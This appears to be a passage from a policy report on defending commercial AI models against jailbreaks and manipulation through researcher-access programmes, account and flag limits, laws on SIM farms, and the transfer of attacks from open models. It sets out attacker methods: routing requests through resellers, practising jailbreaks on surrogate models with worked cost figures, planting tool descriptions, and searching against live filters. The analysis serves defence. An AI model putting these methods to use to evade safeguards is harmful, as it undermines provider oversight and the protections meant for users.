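Attackers would also want an exemption. In its February report on distillation, Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A programme that accepted anyone who claimed to be a researcher would undo much of what the other measures achieve.

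OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber shows one way to narrow the exemption. OpenAI reviews each applicant and approves a specific person or organisation for a specific project and model. For GPT-6 Cyber, its specialist hacking model, customers must also list the network addresses they will send requests from, which makes a stolen key less useful on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may flag legitimate security research. Suspensions usually last seven days, but users suspended by mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

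But the programme serves people who do security work with the model, and someone who wants to test the model's own safeguards may need a separate agreement. Companies also have an interest in approving testers who are likely to judge them favourably. An independent body could choose the researchers, and the provider could raise their flag limit, rather than remove it, and keep full logs. Researchers who study product ranks or tool choice would gain little from this, since their test queries seldom draw flags, and would benefit more from access to marketplaces' selection records.

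### Laws and official guidance

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on the large-scale copying of American AI models by Chinese companies. The agencies describe companies that spread requests across AI providers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers that hide who the user is, and that switch routes automatically when one stops working. They recommend voluntary countermeasures. A jailbreaker could use the same routes. These routes also make the formula at the start of this section harder to apply, because *K* has to include accounts on every platform that sells the model, and no single platform operator can see them all.

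Some laws could raise the price of accounts. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that vendors use to receive verification messages. If the law eventually raised the British price of a verification from $0.10 to the Japanese level, 660 verifications would cost $3,250 instead of $66. After Russia passed a similar law, which banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. This suggests that a national law is of limited use to an AI company that accepts foreign numbers.

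The European Union's Digital Services Act matters more for wrongly banned users. Anthropic publishes reports under the act on enforcement and complaints for some Claude.ai features. Anthropic also says identity checks help it meet legal obligations, but doesn't say which ones.

### If attackers can practise on open models

All of these measures apply to queries to the provider's model, but an attacker can develop attacks on an open model without sending any. Whether this makes rate limits pointless depends on how well those attacks transfer to the provider's model.

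Rate limits do little against manipulated tool descriptions. The target model chose Shi and colleagues' planted tools for most requests even though they had sent it no practice queries, so a rate limit would not have stopped them. Reworded abstracts and product listings kept roughly a third to three fifths of their gains when used on a different model from the one they were tuned on. Limits on the real system could keep a seller or author from getting the rest, but only by restricting queries that look entirely ordinary.

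The available evidence suggests that jailbreaks transfer less reliably. On GPT-5, fixed templates succeeded less than half as often as the best search method, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a quarter as often. Like surrogate-tuned texts, these templates don't adapt to the target, but the comparison is rough because people wrote them by hand rather than tuning them on a surrogate. Still, it suggests that feedback from the target helps an attacker, and a provider can make that feedback harder to get.

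Practice on a surrogate model can still reduce the number of queries a jailbreaker has to risk on the target. Suppose one draft in a hundred works on the target, and the surrogate rejects 90% of the useless drafts but also half of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the attacker then sends 104, of which five work, so each success takes about 21 queries instead of 100. A plain rate limit would not noticeably slow the attacker in either case, but a cap of ten flags a week could still cause a delay if most failures drew a flag.

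Open models help an attacker less against a provider's separate filter, which the attacker can't download. Partly for this reason, Davies and colleagues sent their search's 660,000 queries to live filters. Limits on flags and accounts can make this kind of search much more expensive. But an attacker doesn't need to get past the filter if an open model can already do the task, so the protection covers only tasks that the commercial model does better.
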